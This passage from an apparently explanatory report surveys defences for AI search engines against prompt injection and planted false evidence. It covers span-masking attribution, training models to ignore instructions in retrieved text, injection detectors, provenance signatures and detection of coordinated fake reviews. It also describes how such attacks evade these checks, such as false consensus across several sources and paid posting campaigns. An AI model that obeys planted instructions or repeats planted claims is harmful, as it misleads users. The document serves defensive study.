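One system keeps a record of each question, its answer and the text given to the generator. When someone reports a bad answer, the system selects suspicious spans from that text, hides them and runs the generator again. If the bad answer disappears when a span is hidden, that span probably contributed to it. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so an operator can use it with a commercial model. Across two question sets, five kinds of attack and six models, it had the best overall balance between finding the planted text and wrongly flagging other text.

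This cleans up after an attack but does not protect the first answer. It also relies on someone noticing the problem, which is uncertain because people rarely check sources. Attacks that rely on several sources agreeing could be harder to trace, because hiding one of three planted reviews may leave the recommendation unchanged. The operator would then need to hide several at once, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. On the open web, the engine would also have to remove the page from its index promptly. Doubao was still citing the Fudan team's posts four days after they were deleted.

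### Training models to ignore instructions

A developer can train a model to ignore commands in retrieved text. The training examples contain documents with planted instructions, and the model learns to give the answer it would have given without those instructions. If a headphone listing includes an instruction to put that product first, the training response ranks the products on their merits.

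Planted instructions had only a weak effect on Claude Sonnet 5 in the SIREN experiment and on the models in SearchGEO, which is consistent with training of this kind. Neither experiment compared the same model with and without the training, so they can't show how much it contributed. Trained models still receive retrieved text in the same sequence of tokens as the real instructions, and training makes them less likely to obey planted instructions without ruling it out. Attacks on GPT-4.1-mini as a reranker had high success rates, so resistance can't be assumed in every task.

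Separate detectors can remove instructions before the model reads them. Cui and Liu describe one, Instruct-Detector, that uses signals from a model to find hidden instructions and can split a document to remove only the affected part. They also discuss research on detectors that raise false alarms because of particular trigger words. An article about prompt injection may quote the same phrases that attackers use, and an engine that removed such articles could not answer questions on the subject.

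These defences don't extend to false evidence. A web page has no authority to give the model orders, so the model can safely ignore any order it finds there without checking facts. But it can't ignore every claim that a product won a comparison test, because the user asked it to find that kind of information, and a false claim may use the same words as a true one. In the Queensland test, Meta's detector initially missed nearly all the fake reviews.

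Some developers also train models to resist false content. Xu and colleagues list RbFT, which trains a model on misleading and counterfactual documents. This can teach a model to rely more on its memory when a document contradicts it, but that helps little with a new product and could make the model reject a genuine change, such as a price cut. Sceptical prompts have a similar problem, which may be why they helped in SearchGEO but backfired in FORGE.

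Xu and colleagues found almost no defences against attacks that promote claims such as "product X is worth buying" to influence answers to many future questions. Such a claim has no single correct answer for a fact-checker to look up. They propose measuring changes in how favourably a system describes a product across many related questions, which could reveal a campaign that isn't visible in any single answer.

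### Provenance and independent sources

If the wording of a claim can't show whether it is true, a defence has to use other information, such as who published it. Xu and colleagues describe two proposals for tracking such information. D-RAG checks the origin of content through a decentralised system before adding it to the collection. Proof-Carrying Answers attaches cryptographic records that connect an answer to its evidence.

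A cryptographic signature can show that a particular publisher issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. This would help against someone who impersonates a real health agency or tampers with a stored document. It doesn't show that the document is true, because a seller can sign a fake review, and the invented institute behind the Cactus Gravity Protocol could have signed its own pages. Checking provenance is more useful in a company's document store, where the operator knows who should be able to add material and can reject everything else.

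Another method in the survey, RA-RAG, gives more weight to sources it estimates to be credible. This could reduce the influence of accounts with no history, but it could also disadvantage honest newcomers and ordinary customers, whose experience shoppers often want to read about. Reordering pages by type of publisher had only a modest effect in FORGE.

RAGShield checks numerical claims by comparing them across sources and over time. Xu and colleagues consider it notably effective even against an attacker who knows the rules. It is better suited to claims like a company's revenue or the weight of a pair of headphones than to opinions about which pair is best. Comparing sources also helps only if the attacker doesn't control most of them.

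An engine would therefore need to test whether apparently separate sources are independent. As the earlier calculation showed, three positive reviews are much stronger evidence when they are independent than when one person wrote them all. Grouping related reviews and counting each group once would remove most of the advantage of planting several.

An engine could easily trace SearchGEO's citation chains back to one origin by following the links. The false-consensus sources had no such links, so connecting them would require information from outside the text, such as when accounts posted, who registered the sites and what else the accounts promoted. Search companies and publishing platforms may have this information. A platform could have spotted the burst of posts from the vendor that the Fudan team hired, but a generator that reads only the posts could not.

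These signals will sometimes connect honest sources too. Several reviewers may publish on the same morning because a manufacturer's embargo has ended, and news sites often reprint the same agency report. The engine should count the reprints as one source, but doing the same with the reviewers would discard independent tests of the product. A useful evaluation would measure both how many planted groups the engine detects and how many independent sources it wrongly combines. It would also include attackers who space out their posts and use accounts with separate histories, tactics that should cost considerably more than the $14 package the Fudan team bought.
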